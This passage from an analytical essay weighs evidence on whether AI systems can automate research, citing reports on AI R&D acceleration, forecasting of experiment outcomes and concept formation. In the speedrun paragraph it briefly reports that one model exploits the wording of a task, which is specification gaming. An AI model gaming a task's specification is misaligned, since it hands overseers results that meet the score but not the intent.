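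None of these studies improved one component while holding the others fixed. A useful experiment would give agents an expert's judgement at selected points, for example by telling them on the second day which direction to keep. Evaluation would have been the bottleneck if their papers then became publishable, but not if they kept the right direction and still designed bad experiments.

### Rapid progress on everything around the idea

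AI is improving quickly at other parts of research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published by METR on 20 November 2026, reports that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. Models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score. The length of the tasks, largely in software, that models can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months, and the best public models now reach 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers.

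A contest to train an image classifier as quickly as possible shows what models can do when they have a clear score to beat. According to *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made mostly shallow changes, such as cutting the number of passes through the training data from 10.5 to between 9 and 9.75, while Fable introduced new ideas. Those ideas make it harder to argue that models can only adjust what people have already built, though, as the title indicates, Fable also tends to exploit the wording of a task.

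Inside companies, agents are taking over longer tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the increase may be due to researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

Across task types, agents didn't always do better on checkable work than on work that requires judgement. They succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, which involves deciding whether something has gone wrong, but at only 25% of assignments to write code for running finished models, even though such code can be tested. A familiar judgement with clear warning signs may be easier than a difficult piece of engineering.

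People still supplied most of the important ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. Some said they developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, by talking with Codex. One said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Several researchers thought agents still lacked research taste, while another had no confidence that people would stay ahead in ideas for long.

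Another METR report, from 5 November, found that AI capabilities at Anthropic had been advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the report attributes most of the acceleration to AI's own contribution to research and identifies no bottleneck that would prevent more. This is compatible with the failures of unsupervised agents, because a researcher with good judgement can use 20 agents that lack it, as long as checking their work takes less time than doing it. The arrangement would become a problem only if the agents produced results faster than people could assess them.

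Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) warns forecasters against "streetlighting", which means extrapolating trends in convenient measures such as computing power or benchmark scores. It proposes a list of more than 60 research tasks, each rated by how far AI has automated it. The list would at least show which tasks existing measures leave out, though the ratings are judgements.

### Forecasting which idea will work

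A researcher who calls an idea promising is partly predicting how an experiment will turn out. If research judgement is only prediction, then a system with poor judgement is a poor predictor of experiments, and those who see prediction as the main missing capability are right.

Wen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules, and asked which idea had done better on a set of benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs, gave it a tool for finding related papers, and tested it on 1,585 pairs published after the model's training data ended. They also recruited 25 experts for comparison.

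| Forecaster | Pairs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Trained system | Language research | 64.4% |
| Human experts | Language research | 48.9% |
| Trained system | Full test set | 77% |
| Trained system | Unpublished ideas | 63.6% |

The experts did no better than the 50% expected from guessing. Neither did o3, a stronger reasoning model without the special training, even with the same search tool. A model could therefore learn to forecast results from examples, much as AlphaZero's value function learned from finished games.

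The comparison doesn't show that the system had better research judgement than the experts. Researchers normally choose among ideas in their own specialism, and can run a quick experiment before committing to one. Published papers also leave out most of the ideas that failed. The lower score on unpublished ideas suggests that the system may do less well on the choices researchers actually face. Even with a score of 63.6%, though, it would still save money when each experiment is expensive.

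Some of the agents' failures look like forecasting errors of this kind. An agent that could predict expert reviewers' responses would detect that its paper wasn't ready. SDPO goes further in combining the components, because it uses a model's predictions to judge each token the model wrote.

A researcher can't choose which experiment to run from accurate forecasts alone. If a model is 99% sure of a result, running the experiment provides only about 0.08 bits of information on average. If it gives each of two outcomes a 50% chance, the experiment provides one bit. But a coin toss also provides one bit, so someone still has to decide whether the experiment's result matters.

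A model could try to predict that too, by forecasting which papers other researchers will cite or which treatments patients will want. It would then be predicting people's evaluations, and someone would have to decide whose evaluations to use and over what period. A 1998 forecast of the next year's citations would have undervalued the LSTM. Forecasting can take over all of evaluation except the choice of what is worth knowing. Wen's system didn't have to make this choice, because researchers had already picked the ideas and the benchmarks.

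### Forming new concepts

Another possible gap doesn't fit neatly under prediction, search or evaluation. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, who both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discussed it in a 2025 dialogue, *Do confident short timelines make sense?*

Benson-Tilsen doubts that language models can form new concepts in the way people do. He thinks they get most of their ability from concepts that people developed and wrote down, so a high test score may show only that the model has absorbed the results of human thinking. A person can form a useful idea from much less data than a model needs. On this view, improving scores are weak evidence that AI will soon be able to do everything a scientist does.

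Demski gives more weight to continued progress. He thinks the difference in creativity may be one of degree, and that longer reasoning and further training could reduce it. Companies can also work on each weakness as they discover it. Benson-Tilsen replies to this kind of argument that fixing known weaknesses one at a time doesn't necessarily produce the general ability people use to deal with unfamiliar ones.

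The concept of a gene shows why this ability is hard to assign to one component. Once biologists had the concept, they could predict which traits would appear in offspring, look for the material that carried those traits, and recognise which breeding experiments were important. A new concept can therefore improve prediction, search and evaluation together. A real system has to find useful concepts, but AIXI doesn't, because its formula sums over every program and so already includes every concept that a program can express.

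The results of 2026, especially the new construction in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, count against the strongest version of Benson-Tilsen's view. If a new mathematical construction counts as a new concept, language models can form new concepts.

Benson-Tilsen could answer that a construction made for one proof is a smaller achievement than a concept like the gene, which reorganised a field. The agents that copied old training methods and varied familiar tests also fit his account better than Demski's. But most human papers don't introduce a lasting concept either, and it usually takes years to find out which ones do. One of the hundreds of manuscripts that OpenAI released in October could contain a lasting concept that nobody has recognised yet.
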